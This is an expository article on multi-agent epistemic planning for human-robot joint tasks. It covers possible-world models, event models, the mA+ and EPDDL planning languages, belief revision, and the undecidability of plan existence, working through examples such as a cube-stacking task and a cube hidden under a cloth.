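# Multi-agent epistemic planning and the use of shared interaction templates

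## Planning among agents who have their own beliefs

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out which actions will lead from a given situation to a desired one. Epistemic planning extends it to what agents know and believe. Besides getting a box onto a shelf, an epistemic planner can have the goal that a colleague knows the box is there, or that a rival does not find out. *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2021) defines the field by such goals, which may concern the state of the world, the agents' beliefs about it, and their knowledge of one another's knowledge. The subject matters particularly to robotics, because a person who shares a table or a kitchen with a robot does not see everything the robot does.

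### The tower task

In a task from a series of robotics workshops on joint action, a human and a robot sit at a table and have to stack four cubes in a fixed order, then put a triangle on top. The task appeared on the page of fja2014 at RO-MAN (2014), and FJA@RSS2018's *Benchmark* (2018) describes it in full. Each participant has some of the cubes within reach. Either can take an object from the table or the pile, put one on the pile, hand one over, or support the pile while the other works. The organisers deliberately left open who places the triangle and expected the two to negotiate it at the end. They also listed possible failures: a brick falls where the agent who needs it cannot reach it, the pile collapses, or an agent stacks in the wrong order or does nothing.

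Classical planning handles the version in which nothing goes wrong. Its ingredients are few, and Burigana and Fabiano (2026), in *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language*, the official guideline for the epistemic track of the 2026 planning competition, build their account of epistemic planning up from them. A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment, such as "cube 1 is on the table" or "the robot's hand is empty"; any fact missing from the set is false. An *action* has a *precondition*, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. Clodic and Alami (2021), in *What Is It to Implement a Human-Robot Joint Action?*, give the example of placing a cube in a four-block version of the task. The precondition is that the agent has the cube in hand. The effects are that the agent no longer has it in hand and that the cube is on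 the stack. If an action deletes the facts $D$ and adds the facts $A$, it turns the state $S$ into

$$S' = (S \setminus D) \cup A.$$

A *goal* is a condition on the final state, here that the tower is finished. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when it is performed.

Suppose that cubes 1 and 3 start in front of the robot, cubes 2 and 4 in front of the human, and the triangle between them. A plan then has ten steps, two for each of the five objects. The robot takes cube 1 and puts it down as the base, the human takes cube 2 and stacks it, and so on up to the triangle. Checking such a plan only requires applying the formula ten times, starting from the initial state, and looking at the result.

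The bookkeeping is this simple because classical planning assumes that every action has one certain outcome, that the planner knows the full initial state, that nothing changes except through the actions in the plan, and that there is only one set of facts. These assumptions may be adequate for a robot alone in a warehouse, but the tower involves two participants, and the second acts on beliefs about the table that may differ from the planner's.

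### A plan that fails because of a belief

Suppose cube 4 is near the left edge of the table, where both the human and the robot can reach it. While the human looks away, the robot moves the cube behind the half-built tower to make room for its arm. The planner updates its state correctly. Its next step, "the human takes cube 4 from behind the tower", has a true precondition, so the plan is sound by classical standards. But the human did not see the move and reaches for the left edge, where the cube no longer is.

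The planner's state described the table correctly but had no place to record that the human still believed cube 4 was at the left edge. The benchmark as the organisers wrote it avoids this problem by assuming that each agent can observe the other's activity. The problem arises when an agent is not watching. Burigana and Fabiano include an example in which one agent moves a block while the others are not looking. Afterwards the mover believes that the block is in its new position, and the others keep their earlier beliefs.

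Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, measured how often a planner runs into this problem. They compared an older planner for human-robot teams, which assumed that everybody learns of every action immediately, with a newer version that kept a separate estimate of the human's beliefs. In one of their two test domains, the human and robot cook pasta, and the failure takes the same form as at the tower. The pasta has been moved to the kitchen, but the human still believes it is in the next room, and the plan sends the human there to fetch it. The older planner produced a workable plan in 21.8% of cases on average, and the newer one did so in all of them. About four fifths of the failures came from an action that somebody could not carry out. The rest were deadlocks, such as the human waiting for the robot to add salt that is already in the pot.

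Much of that gap arises because the researchers gave the human and the robot different initial beliefs in 448 of the 512 starting states. The older planner succeeded in all of the remaining states, but in only about one in ten of those where beliefs differed. The test does not measure how often beliefs differ in a real kitchen. The "human" was also a model inside the planner, so the 100% means that the plans were consistent with that model. Still, the test is convincing evidence that plans can fail when they assume shared beliefs.

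### Telling and showing

The robot can fix this by telling the human where the cube is. To plan this, a planner has to treat telling as an action, and Favier and colleagues give it the same form as any other action. Its precondition is that the speaker and listener hold different beliefs about a fact, and its effect is that the listener adopts the speaker's belief. Saying "Cube 4 is behind the tower" achieves the goal that the human believes cube 4 is there, without moving anything on the table. The human's next reach depends on that belief as much as on the cube's position.

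The harder decision for a robot is when to keep quiet. Announcing every fact would be tiresome, and people pick up a good deal by themselves. In Favier and colleagues' model, a person's beliefs change in four ways: acting, watching someone else act, looking at the present scene, and being told. Looking settles only some facts. Someone who comes back into the kitchen can see that the stove is on but not whether there is salt in the water. At the tower, a human who looks up before reaching will notice cube 4 if it is in plain view, but needs to be told about it if the tower hides it.

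Their planner therefore speaks only when a false belief is *relevant*, meaning that it changes which actions the human could take next or what those actions would do. It then searches for the smallest set of facts that would fix the problem. About 62% of its plans contained a remark, although 87.5% of the cases began with differing beliefs; looking around resolved the difference in many of the others. The relevance test is short-sighted, as its designers acknowledge, because it checks whether the human's next step would differ but not whether that difference would eventually do any harm.

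A robot can inform a human by letting them see an action instead of telling them about it. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) studies a sorting task in which all the cubes from one table must go into one box and all the cubes from another table into a second box. The human leaves to fetch a cube from the second table. If the robot puts both of its own cubes into an opaque box in the meantime, the human can't see on returning which box it used. The robot can tell the human or wait to be asked. It can also hold back its last cube until the human returns, then put it away in view. A human who knows the sorting rule can then infer that the robot's other cube is in the same box.

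The robot at the tower can also wait until the human looks up before moving cube 4. The table ends up in the same state as in the failed plan, and only the human's beliefs differ, so a classical planner has no basis for choosing between the two moments.

### Knowledge, belief, and beliefs about beliefs

In the logic behind epistemic planning, whatever an agent *knows* must be true, but a *belief* may be false. The usual logic of belief requires only that an agent's beliefs not contradict one another. For example, "the human knows that cube 2 is on cube 1" can hold only if cube 2 really is on cube 1, while "the human believes that cube 4 is at the left edge" can hold even if cube 4 is behind the tower. "Epistemic" strictly refers to knowledge, but the field uses it for both. Saying that a robot "believes" something is a convenience, and Clodic and Alami suggest reading it as "simulates the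 belief".

A *nested belief* is a belief about a belief, such as "the robot believes that the human believes that cube 4 is at the left edge." The robot needs this belief to recognize that it should say something. *Modal depth* is the number of nested belief operators in a statement, so that example has depth 2. "The human believes that the robot believes that the human believes that cube 4 is at the left edge" has depth 3. If a human with this belief has seen the cube move, they will expect the robot to tell them and may wait for it to do so. Planners differ in the depth of nesting they handle. Favier and colleagues' planner estimates the human's possibly false beliefs about the scene, and Shekhar and colleagues extended the approach to knowledge two levels deep.

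*Common belief* has no last level. A group has it when everybody believes something, everybody believes that everybody believes it, and so on without end. If $E\varphi$ stands for "everybody in the group believes $\varphi$", then common belief in $\varphi$ is the infinite conjunction

$$C\varphi = E\varphi \land EE\varphi \land EEE\varphi \land \dots$$

For a robot and a human to commonly believe that the triangle goes on last, it is not enough that both believe it. Each must also believe that the other believes it, and so on. Suppose both believe that the human should place the triangle, but the robot also believes that the human expects the robot to do it. The robot may then reach for the triangle at the same moment as the human. A statement made aloud to both, with each aware that the other has heard it, establishes all these levels of belief at once. Burigana and Fabiano treat public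 announcements of this kind as the simplest epistemic actions. Two private messages with the same content would leave each listener unsure what the other had heard.

### Whose plan it is

The ten-step plan for the tower prescribed actions for both participants. Some planners for human-robot teams work this way. The one Clodic and Alami describe computes a single plan for the robot and the human. It can balance the workload between them and delay choosing who does a step until the step is due. Such a plan works if the human has agreed to it or is willing to follow it.

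Because a robot cannot control a person as it would another machine, the planner of Favier and colleagues chooses the robot's actions but only predicts the human's. It models how the human might do the task, including an estimate of the human's beliefs, and looks for robot behaviour that succeeds whichever way the human proceeds. The robot can still influence the human's choices by making a remark or leaving an object within easy reach.

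Which agents a planner controls is separate from whose information it uses. Burigana and Fabiano distinguish the view of an outside observer who has all the facts from the local view of one agent, who may have to keep several possibilities open. An observer above the table could tell whether the human glanced up while cube 4 was moving. The robot, with its camera on the pile, might have missed this and would then need a plan that works in both cases. Many systems mix the two views. Favier and colleagues and Shekhar and colleagues present planners that control only the robot, but both groups assume that the robot's beliefs about the world are always correct. This assumption keeps the problem manageable but leaves out the robot's own mistakes.

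### Policies and uncertain outcomes

Once the human is free to choose, the robot needs a *policy*, which maps situations to actions, instead of a fixed list of actions. For example, if cube 2 is on top and cube 3 is within reach, the robot takes cube 3; if cube 3 has fallen on the human's side, the robot asks for it. *Planning for Human-Agent collaboration using Social Practices* (Miller, Dignum and Dignum, 2018) defines a solution to the tower task as a policy for one agent. Each rule need only include the facts that matter for the choice, so a single rule can cover many states.

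*Fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning* is the standard way to compute such policies. An action may have several possible outcomes, and the planner observes which one occurred before choosing the next action. For example, when the robot puts cube 3 on the pile, the pile may hold or collapse. A planner can treat the human's free choices in the same way, by including everything the human might do next among the possible outcomes of the robot's action. The number of cases grows quickly, since three options on each of five turns give 243 possible sequences of human choices. "Fully observable" means only that the planner observes each outcome, so the human may still miss one and hold different beliefs.

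How practical this kind of planning is depends on how much computation it takes to reason about beliefs, and how much of that reasoning a template known to all the participants can replace. The robot may have to track what the human believes about the table, what the human thinks the robot believes, and every way in which either could change. If both already take it for granted that they alternate and that the human finishes the tower, the robot has less to work out about what the human expects. Frank Dignum and colleagues have formalised such templates as "social practices", and Miller and colleagues tested the idea on the tower task with an existing planner.

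## Describing beliefs and actions with possible worlds

Dynamic epistemic logic, a family of logics for reasoning about how information changes, lets a planner represent agents' differing beliefs, which it could not do in the failed plan for cube 4. It represents an agent's beliefs by the situations the agent considers possible, and an action by the events that each agent thinks may be taking place. Logicians were already describing actions this way, with what they call event models, before *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) used these models as the actions of a planning problem. As a result, both the states and the actions of a plan include the agents' points of view.

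The modelling steps are always the same: list the facts and the agents, draw the possible worlds and the links between them, write an event model for each action, and apply the actions to the worlds. For example, a cube lies under a cloth between a robot and a human. The cube is either red or blue, neither of them knows which, and their ignorance is common knowledge. The example needs one fact, *red* (if it is false, the cube is blue), and two agents, $r$ for the robot and $h$ for the human.

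### Worlds and links

The cube is red in one possible world, $w_1$, and blue in the other, $w_2$. Suppose it is red, so that $w_1$ is the actual world, called the *designated* world. A link for an agent from one world to another means that if the first world were actual, the agent would consider the second possible. Neither agent can tell the colours apart through the cloth, so each has links from each world to itself and to the other.

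Formally, an epistemic model is a triple $M = (W, R, L)$. $W$ is a finite, non-empty set of worlds, $R_i$ is the set of links for agent $i$, and $L(w)$ is the set of facts true in world $w$. Together with its designated worlds, the model forms an epistemic state. The central definition is the truth condition for "agent $i$ believes $\varphi$":

$$(M,w) \models B_i\varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad (M,v) \models \varphi \text{ for every } v \text{ such that } w R_i v.$$

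An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. The robot does not believe that the cube is red, because one of its links from $w_1$ leads to $w_2$, where the cube is not red. We evaluate a nested belief by following the outer agent's links and then the inner agent's, one step for each belief operator. A group has common belief in $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true in every world reachable through a chain of the group's links. We can therefore check common belief on a finite diagram, even though it is defined by an infinite conjunction.

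Links between non-actual worlds matter as much as the others, and beginners easily leave them out. Burigana and Fabiano describe three agents who watch some stacked blocks through cameras at different angles. One agent can see the hidden block and is certain where it is. The model still needs links for that agent between the two non-actual worlds, because the other agents don't know what it can see and think it may be as uncertain as they are.

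### Knowledge and belief

The same definition applies to both knowledge and belief, but they differ in the conditions placed on the links. Each condition corresponds to a principle about the agent.

| Principle | Formula | Condition on the links | Required for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (T) | $B_i\varphi \to \varphi$ | Every world has a link to itself (reflexive) | Knowledge |
| Consistency (D) | $B_i\varphi \to \neg B_i\neg\varphi$ | Every world has a link to some world (serial) | Belief |
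| Positive introspection (4) | $B_i\varphi \to B_iB_i\varphi$ | If $w$ links to $v$ and $v$ to $u$, then $w$ links to $u$ (transitive) | Both |
| Negative introspection (5) | $\neg B_i\varphi \to B_i\neg B_i\varphi$ | If $w$ links to $v$ and to $u$, then $v$ links to $u$ (Euclidean) | Both |

Another principle, K, holds in all these models: an agent who believes an implication and its premise also believes the conclusion. This is an idealization, since a person stacking cubes may never draw the conclusion. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, consists of K, T, 4 and 5, and the usual logic of belief, KD45, replaces T with D. Under S5, an agent's links divide the worlds into groups that the agent cannot tell apart, and the agent always considers the actual world possible. KD45 allows false beliefs because the actual world may lie outside everything the agent considers possible. Every S5 model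 also satisfies KD45, since T links each world to itself and D only requires a link to some world. The cube's starting state is an S5 model.

### A look that the human watches

The robot lifts a corner of the cloth and looks. The human sees the robot look but can't see the colour. An event model for such an action is a quadruple $(E, Q, pre, post)$. $E$ is a set of events and $Q_i$ contains agent $i$'s links between them. The precondition $pre(e)$ is a formula that must hold in a world for event $e$ to happen there. The postcondition $post(e,p)$ determines whether fact $p$ is true afterwards. A postcondition of $\top$ makes $p$ true, $\bot$ makes it false, and $p$ leaves it unchanged.

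Modeling this look requires two events. In $e$, which has precondition *red*, the robot sees red; in $f$, which has precondition *not red*, it sees blue. Neither event changes the cube. The robot can tell the events apart, so its only links are from $e$ to $e$ and from $f$ to $f$. The human can't, so the human also has links from $e$ to $f$ and from $f$ to $e$.

The *product update* combines a state with an action. If $W_d$ and $E_d$ are the designated worlds and events, the new state has

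$$
\begin{aligned}
W' &= \{(w,e) \mid w \in W,\ e \in E,\ (M,w) \models pre(e)\}\\
R'_i &= \{((w,e),(v,f)) \in W' \times W' \mid wR_iv \text{ and } eQ_if\}\\
L'(w,e) &= \{p \mid (M,w) \models post(e,p)\}\\
W'_d &= W' \cap (W_d \times E_d).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line pairs each world with every event that could happen in it. The second makes a new pair possible for an agent if the agent considered the old world possible and considers the event possible. The third computes the new facts, and the fourth tracks what is actual by designating each surviving pair of a designated world and a designated event. With one world, one event and simple effects, the update reduces to the classical formula $S' = (S \setminus D) \cup A$.

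In the example, two of the four candidate pairs survive, $(w_1,e)$ and $(w_2,f)$; the robot cannot see red in a world where the cube is blue. The robot has a link from each new world to itself only, so in the actual world $(w_1,e)$ it knows that the cube is red. The human has links between both worlds and still doesn't know the colour. But in each of those worlds the robot knows which colour it is, so

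$$B_h(B_r\,red \lor B_r\,\neg red)$$

holds. The human knows that the robot knows the colour, and can ask.

An outside observer would designate only $w_1$ and $e$. A robot that is planning the look doesn't yet know what it will see, so it designates both worlds and both events. The action is applicable if every designated world satisfies the precondition of at least one designated event. After the update, the robot has two designated worlds with no link of its own between them. Bolander and Andersen interpret the missing link as uncertainty only at planning time. The robot cannot tell now which world it will be in, but it will be able to tell once it is there. A link would mean that the robot expected to be unsure even after looking. This distinction lets a planner include a look in a plan because it will be useful, before anyone knows what it will reveal.

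### A look that nobody notices

The next example starts from the original two worlds, but the human is facing away when the robot looks. The event model now needs a third event, *nil*, in which nothing happens. Its precondition is always true, and it changes no facts. The robot's links still go from each event to itself. The human's links from all three events lead only to *nil*, because the human believes that nothing is happening.

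Two of the six candidate pairs, $(w_1,f)$ and $(w_2,e)$, fail their preconditions, which leaves the four worlds $(w_1,e)$, $(w_2,f)$, $(w_1,nil)$ and $(w_2,nil)$. From the actual world $(w_1,e)$, the robot's only link is back to that same world. The human has links to the two *nil* worlds, which together are an exact copy of the starting state. In both of them the robot has links to a world where the cube is red and one where it is blue, so the human falsely believes that the robot doesn't know the colour. The human also believes it is common belief that neither of them knows.

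No chain of links leads from the actual world to $(w_2,f)$, so the other three worlds determine what everybody believes. The fourth matters only when the robot plans before looking, while blue is still possible. The human no longer has a link from the actual world to itself, so principle T fails, though all the KD45 conditions hold. The robot's unnoticed look has therefore turned a model of knowledge into a model of belief, and it has also doubled the number of worlds. The next section covers the extra computation that such growth requires and the fact that no general procedure can decide whether a plan exists.

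Modelling the human as hearing nothing and suspecting nothing is a choice. Bolander and Andersen chose differently in their version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether children attribute beliefs to other people. Sally leaves the room while a marble is in her basket, and Ann moves it to a box. Their event model has one event in which Ann leaves the marble alone and another in which she moves it. Sally cannot tell the two apart, since everybody knows that Ann could have moved the marble, so she ends up *unsure* where it is. In the usual telling of the test, she wrongly believes it is still in the basket. Their models cannot represent this false belief because they use S5 links, which represent knowledge. The choice matters for a robot because a person who is unsure will probably look before reaching, while a person who is mistaken will reach for the wrong place.

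### Kinds of action, kinds of observer

Drawing an event model for every action and every combination of observers is tedious. In *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains*, Baral, Gelfond and colleagues (2015) proposed $m\mathcal{A}+$, a notation that derives the belief changes from a few English-like statements written by the modeller. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) describes its successor, $m\mathcal{A}^*$, as the most widely accepted comprehensive language of this sort for epistemic planning.

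Both languages have three types of action. An *ontic*, or world-altering, action changes physical facts, as when the robot moves cube 4. A *sensing* action reveals whether a fact is true, such as looking under the cloth. An *announcement* changes what the listeners believe. For the cube, the statements might be `lift_cloth causes uncovered` for an ontic action, `look determines red` for a sensing action, and `tell announces red` for an announcement.

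For each action, every agent is one of three kinds of observer. A full observer is aware of the action and its result, a partial observer is aware of the action but not its result, and an oblivious agent is unaware of the action and believes that nothing happened. In the first look, the robot was a full observer and the human was a partial one, and in the second, the human was oblivious. In $m\mathcal{A}+$, ontic actions have no partial observers, because watching someone open a box is enough to learn that it is open. The modeller writes `robot observes look` to make the robot a full observer, and `human aware_of look if watching` to make the human a partial observer when `watching` is true.

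The condition at the end of the last statement allows a planner to influence which agents are paying attention. Baral and colleagues give the example of three agents, A, B and C, in a room with a coin in a locked box. A has the key and wants to find out which side of the coin is up. She also wants B to know that she has found out, and C to remain unaware of it. She plans to distract C, signal B to look at the box, then open it and peek. The first two steps change who will be watching when she peeks, without revealing anything about the coin.

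The notation of $m\mathcal{A}+$ is brief because it assumes that announcements are truthful, that listeners always believe them, and that observers know who else is observing and who isn't. It therefore can't describe a robot that wrongly thinks the human has looked away. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Action Language mA\*, with Higher-Order Action Observability* (Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues, 2024) gives the language a new semantics that treats observability dynamically and agent by agent. *Recent Improvements to mA* (Son) extends the language to false beliefs, false beliefs about beliefs, and untruthful announcements.

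### A common input language

Until recently, most epistemic planners had their own input format, which made it hard to run two of them on the same problem. *E-PDDL* (2021) was an early attempt at a standard, modelled on PDDL, the usual input language of classical planning. Burigana and Fabiano's EPDDL, published in January 2026, covers event models in general.

An EPDDL description has three parts. An *action type library* specifies how many events each event model has and how they are linked for each type of observer, without mentioning agents or facts. The *domain* contains the facts, the events with their preconditions and effects, and the actions, each of which fills in an action type and assigns agents to observer types. The *problem* lists the agents, the initial worlds and the goal. Separating the structure of event models from the agents avoids much repetition, since a private announcement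 heard by two agents out of three would otherwise need a separate event model for each pair. Burigana and Fabiano prove that any ordinary event model can be written in the new form, so no expressive power is lost, and that in a given state the new form always yields an ordinary event model.

With headers and declarations omitted, the cube under the cloth looks like this:

```
; action type library
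(:action-type look-type
  :events (?e ?f ?nil)
  :observability-types (Fully Partially Oblivious)
  :relations
    (Fully     (:and (?e ?e) (?f ?f) (?nil ?nil))
     Partially (:and (?e ?e) (?e ?f) (?f ?e) (?f ?f) (?nil ?nil))
     Oblivious (:and (?e ?nil) (?f ?nil) (?nil ?nil)))
  :designated (?e ?f)
  :conditions (?e :trivial-postconditions
               ?f :trivial-postconditions
               ?nil :trivial-event))

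; domain
(:event sees-red  :precondition (red))
(:event sees-blue :precondition (not (red)))
(:event nil)
(:action look
  :parameters (?i - agent)
  :action-type (look-type (sees-red) (sees-blue) (nil))
  :observability-conditions (:and
    (?i Fully)
    (:forall (?j - agent | (/= ?i ?j))
      (?j if (watching ?j) Partially else Oblivious))))

; problem
(:agents Robot Human)
(:init
  :worlds (w1 w2)
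  :relations (Robot (:forall (?w ?v - world) (?w ?v))
              Human (:forall (?w ?v - world) (?w ?v)))
  :labels (w1 (:and (red) (watching Human))
           w2 (watching Human))
  :designated (w1))
(:goal ([Human] ([Kw. Robot] (red))))
```

The goal is for the human to believe that the robot knows whether the cube is red (`Kw.` means "knows whether"). A single `look` by the robot achieves it. The update again produces four worlds, because the action type always includes the null event, but only the two without *nil* are reachable from the actual world. If `(watching Human)` is deleted from both initial worlds, the human doesn't notice the look and the goal fails.

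An initial S5 state can be written more briefly as a list of formulas about what is true and what is common knowledge. By default, agents are uncertain about any fact that the list does not mention for them. This suits the colour of the cube, but if the list omits that it is common knowledge that the human is watching, the state will have four worlds instead of two.

### Observers in the wrong place

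Modellers can easily make mistakes about who observes an action because the languages have different defaults. *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (2020) points out that under $m\mathcal{A}^*$, an agent is oblivious unless the modeller states otherwise. If the modeller forgets to state that the human watches the robot look, the human in the model will believe that the robot is still ignorant, and the planner may add a remark to correct a false belief that the real human doesn't have. EPDDL guards against such omissions by requiring an observability condition for every agent or an explicit default, though that default may be wrong.

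EPDDL's simplest action type, `basic`, carries the opposite risk. It has one event, which all agents observe in full, and it is the only type available to a domain that imports no library. Writing the look as a `basic` action with the event `sees-red` removes $w_2$ for both agents, so in the model the human learns the colour without seeing the cube. This error is probably worse in practice than the other. An unnecessary remark is a nuisance, but a planner that wrongly treats everyone as informed will leave out a remark that somebody needs. The older planner that Favier and colleagues tested effectively treated every action as public.

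Even the official guideline appears to contain a slip of this kind. One sample action type, for announcements that some agents only partly follow, gives partial observers links between all the events, including the null event, so they would not be sure that anyone had spoken. Burigana and Fabiano's worked example of a watched peek omits those links, as does the fragment above.

### An agent with no possible world

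A different failure can occur even when the modeller has specified the observers correctly. In the earlier example, the robot moved cube 4 behind the tower while the human looked away. The resulting model has two worlds. In the actual world the cube is behind the tower, and in the other it is still at the left edge. The human's only link leads to the second world, so that is the only one the human considers possible. The human then leans over and sees the cube behind the tower. This event has the precondition that the cube is there, which is false in the world the human considers possible. The update therefore deletes that world for the human, who is left with no possible worlds.

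With no links left, the human believes every formula $\varphi$, because there is no linked world where $\varphi$ is false. For example, the human believes that the cube is behind the tower, that it isn't, and that the tower is finished. Principle D fails, so the model is no longer KD45. This is dangerous for a planner because any goal of the form "the human believes $\varphi$" now counts as achieved. $m\mathcal{A}+$ avoids the problem by assumption, since Baral and colleagues state that they do not consider sensing actions that correct a wrong belief.

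Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, ask how the model should change instead. They start from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's 1985 postulates for how a single rational agent revises its beliefs, and adapt them to a model with several agents. After agent $a$ learns $\varphi$, it should believe $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is not self-contradictory, $a$'s beliefs should be consistent, and what $a$ learned should not make any other agent's beliefs inconsistent. If $\varphi$ was compatible with $a$'s earlier beliefs, $a$ should keep those beliefs and also believe everything that follows from them together with $\varphi$.

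Their first method meets all the adapted postulates for a single revision. But when new information contradicts an agent's beliefs, the method starts again from a model in which nobody believes anything except logical truths, and adds the new belief to that. If the human saw cube 4 behind the tower, for example, the robot would forget where all the other cubes were. Thielscher and Son call the method too strong for practical purposes.

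Their second method uses an event model. If the agent considers the new information possible, the method discards the worlds that conflict with it. Otherwise, it edits each world the agent considers possible, changing just enough to make the information true. The human then believes that cube 4 is behind the tower, while the human's other beliefs about the table and all of the robot's stay the same. This method, too, satisfies all the postulates for a single revision, but some of those for repeated revision hold only under restrictions.

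It is less satisfactory for nested beliefs. In the event model, all the other agents believe that nothing has happened, so the robot still believes that the human expects the cube at the left edge, and would still make its remark. As Thielscher and Son define the links, the human believes that the cube is behind the tower but also believes that they themselves believe it is at the left edge, which violates positive introspection. The postulates allow this because they constrain only beliefs about facts, and Thielscher and Son leave principles for nested beliefs to future work. This is a considerable gap, since epistemic planners exist largely to handle nested beliefs.

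Thielscher and Son also describe a third method, which edits every world the agent considers possible without first discarding any, and state that it satisfies all their postulates, including those for repeated revision. It seems to give the wrong result in an ordinary case. If the human believes that the cube under the cloth is either red and large or blue and small, then on learning that it is red, the human should conclude that it is large. The third method instead changes the small blue cube to red, so the human considers a small red cube possible. This appears to conflict with the postulate about compatible information, so the theorem probably needs a further restriction.

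Part of the difficulty is that beliefs can change in two ways. *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (2018) distinguishes *revision*, when an agent gets new information about a world that has stayed the same, from *update*, when an action has changed the world. A human who finds cube 4 behind the tower might conclude "I was wrong about where it was" or "the robot has moved it", and only the second conclusion gives a reason to check the other cubes. The paper's planner, MEPK, has procedures for both kinds of change, which it applies to formulas instead of possible worlds. Thielscher and Son mention another approach, which ranks worlds by plausibility in advance so that an agent can turn to less plausible worlds if the ones it favours are refuted. The modeller has to supply the ranking for each agent.

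## What the belief reasoning costs and how to limit it

Representing beliefs as possible worlds makes planning harder in three ways. Actions can multiply the worlds in a state, larger states take longer to check and update, and the number of different states to search may be infinite. Good engineering reduces the first two problems. The third cannot be solved in general, because no program can decide for every epistemic planning problem whether a plan exists. Designers therefore limit either the actions a planner accepts or how deeply it nests beliefs.

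### How states grow

The product update pairs worlds with events, so a state that starts with $|W|$ worlds has at most

$$|W|\cdot|E|^k$$

worlds after $k$ actions with $|E|$ events each. The robot's unnoticed look under the cloth started from two worlds and needed three events. Ten such looks in a row could therefore produce up to $2\cdot 3^{10} = 118{,}098$ worlds.

They produce far fewer, because each look doubles the number of worlds, as the first one did, so ten looks give 2,048. Only three of those can be reached from the actual world, the same number as after a single look, so a planner can discard the other 2,045 as they appear.

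Some growth is unavoidable, though. Suppose the robot handles ten boxes behind a screen, and the human knows that the robot may or may not have put a cube in each. The human must then consider $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible worlds, even if there was only one at the start. Each world has different facts, so merging any two would lose information.

Larger states also take longer to process. Each level of a nested belief multiplies the worlds that the planner has to visit to check it, and every update has to work out the links between all the surviving worlds. The human's uncertainty about the ten boxes alone takes 1,024² links, or about a million. Even a short plan can pass through enormous states, so checking a finished plan can be hard too. For the tower, it only meant applying one formula ten times, but *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*, by Bolander and colleagues, proves that checking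 epistemic plans in general is PSPACE-hard. That makes it at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes.

### Whether a plan exists

A classical problem with 20 facts has $2^{20}$ states, about a million, so a search that keeps track of visited states must eventually end. In epistemic planning, one fact and two agents are enough for infinitely many states, because two states can agree on all beliefs nested down to depth 10 and differ at depth 11. A planner that tries all plans of one action, then all plans of two, and so on, will find a plan if one exists, but may run forever if none does. Bolander and Andersen showed in 2011 that epistemic planning is *undecidable* in general, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine in every case whether a plan exists.

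Researchers have since looked for restrictions that make it decidable. The two most important restrict the modal depth of the preconditions and whether actions may change facts as well as beliefs. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* (2023) uses the notation $\mathcal{T}(\ell,m)$ for the problems whose preconditions have depth at most $\ell$ and whose postconditions have depth at most $m$, with $m=-1$ if no action changes any fact. The table combines the results surveyed in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) with those in Achilleos (2026), *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*. A "propositional" condition refers only to facts, not beliefs.

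| Preconditions | Changes of fact | Class | Can a procedure always decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any depth | Any | All problems | No |
| Depth at most 2 | None | $\mathcal{T}(2,-1)$ | No |
| Depth at most 1 | Propositional | $\mathcal{T}(1,0)$ | No |
| Depth at most 1 | None | $\mathcal{T}(1,-1)$ | No (Achilleos, April 2026) |
| Propositional | Propositional | $\mathcal{T}(0,0)$ | Yes, in $(n+1)$-EXPTIME for a goal of depth $n$ |
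| Propositional | None | $\mathcal{T}(0,-1)$ | Yes, PSPACE-complete |

$(n+1)$-EXPTIME means that the running time for a goal of depth $n$ is at most a tower of $n+1$ exponentials, so for depth 2 it is something like $2^{2^{2^x}}$. If the only actions are simple ones, such as public and private announcements of facts, the problem is only NP-complete, like many everyday scheduling puzzles.

The boundary between decidable and undecidable planning problems is awkward for robotics. Looking under the cloth has a propositional precondition. But if the robot may say "the cube is red" only when it believes so, the precondition for speaking has depth 1, and no procedure can decide every problem in the resulting class. Switching to a stricter logic of knowledge doesn't help by itself. *A Semantic Approach* lists the problem as undecidable for several agents under all the usual logics, from one with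 no conditions on the links up to S5.

These results concern what a single procedure can do for every problem in a class, so a particular problem may still be easy. A planner may find a six-step plan in a fraction of a second, but the modeller has no guarantee that an unsuccessful search will ever stop.

### Building strings out of beliefs

The case of depth 1 with no changes of fact stayed open longest because its actions cannot store information by changing facts, and their preconditions depend only on the worlds one link away. Achilleos proved it undecidable by showing that a planner for such problems could solve Post's Correspondence Problem, which no procedure can solve.

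That problem starts from a set of blocks, each with one string of 0s and 1s on top and another underneath. The question is whether some sequence of blocks, with repeats allowed, spells the same string along the top as along the bottom. Suppose block A has 1 on top and 10 underneath, and block B has 01 on top and 1 underneath. Then A followed by B spells 101 along both the top and the bottom. The answer is easy to find for these two blocks, but no procedure answers the question correctly for every set.

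Achilleos turns any set of blocks into a planning problem as follows:

1. In the initial state, two branches of worlds leave the actual world, one for the top string and one for the bottom. Each ends in a small loop of worlds, some marked 0 and some marked 1.
2. There is one action for each block. Its event model contains a chain of events spelling the block's two strings, and the product update unrolls the loops to add those symbols to the ends of the branches.
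3. Another action removes the loops, along with a marker that the block actions need. Since no action can bring back a possibility that has gone, the planner can add no more blocks after this.
4. Two further actions remove a final 0 or a final 1. If both branches end in that symbol, both get shorter. If not, the action leaves a sign of failure that no later action can undo.
5. The goal is that both branches have shrunk to nothing without a failure.

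For the blocks above, the plan is to add A, add B, switch to the second stage, then remove 1, 0 and 1. A plan exists exactly when a matching sequence of blocks exists, so a procedure that could always decide whether there is a plan could also decide whether there is a matching sequence. In *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, Bolander (2013) presents an earlier undecidability proof, joint work with Guillaume Aucher, that used the same strategy but encoded the question of whether a simple computer with two counters ever halts.

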